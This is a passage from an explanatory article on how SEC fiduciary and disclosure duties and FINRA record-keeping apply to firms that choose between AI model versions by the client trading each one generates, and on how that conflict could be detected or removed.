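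An adviser would have to disclose more. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation of the fiduciary duty, it is inadequate for a firm to say it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. An adviser that earned money from its clients' trades and chose version B for its higher activity would need to tell clients about that choice. Few firms would want to publish such a disclosure, and the prospect of having to write one may discourage the practice more than the duty itself does.

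A deployer that earns referral fees from brokers through a general chatbot could fall outside both sets of duties if it is neither a broker nor an investment adviser. It could then keep version B without telling anyone, as long as it complied with the fraud rules.

The problem would be hard to find in every case. An examiner who compared the two versions' opinions would find them equally accurate, and the system prompt might contain nothing suspicious. The evidence would be in the test results and the reason the team gave for its choice. If the firm recorded which model version it used, as FINRA suggests, the records would show when version B replaced version A, but not why.

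In its public statements on AI in 2026, including Daly's advice not to wait for guidance, the SEC has left firms to apply these duties themselves. Even without guidance, a firm can remove the conflict in the two-version example by withholding trading figures from the people who choose between versions. When two versions are equally accurate, it could keep the one whose mistakes are split more evenly between optimism and pessimism.
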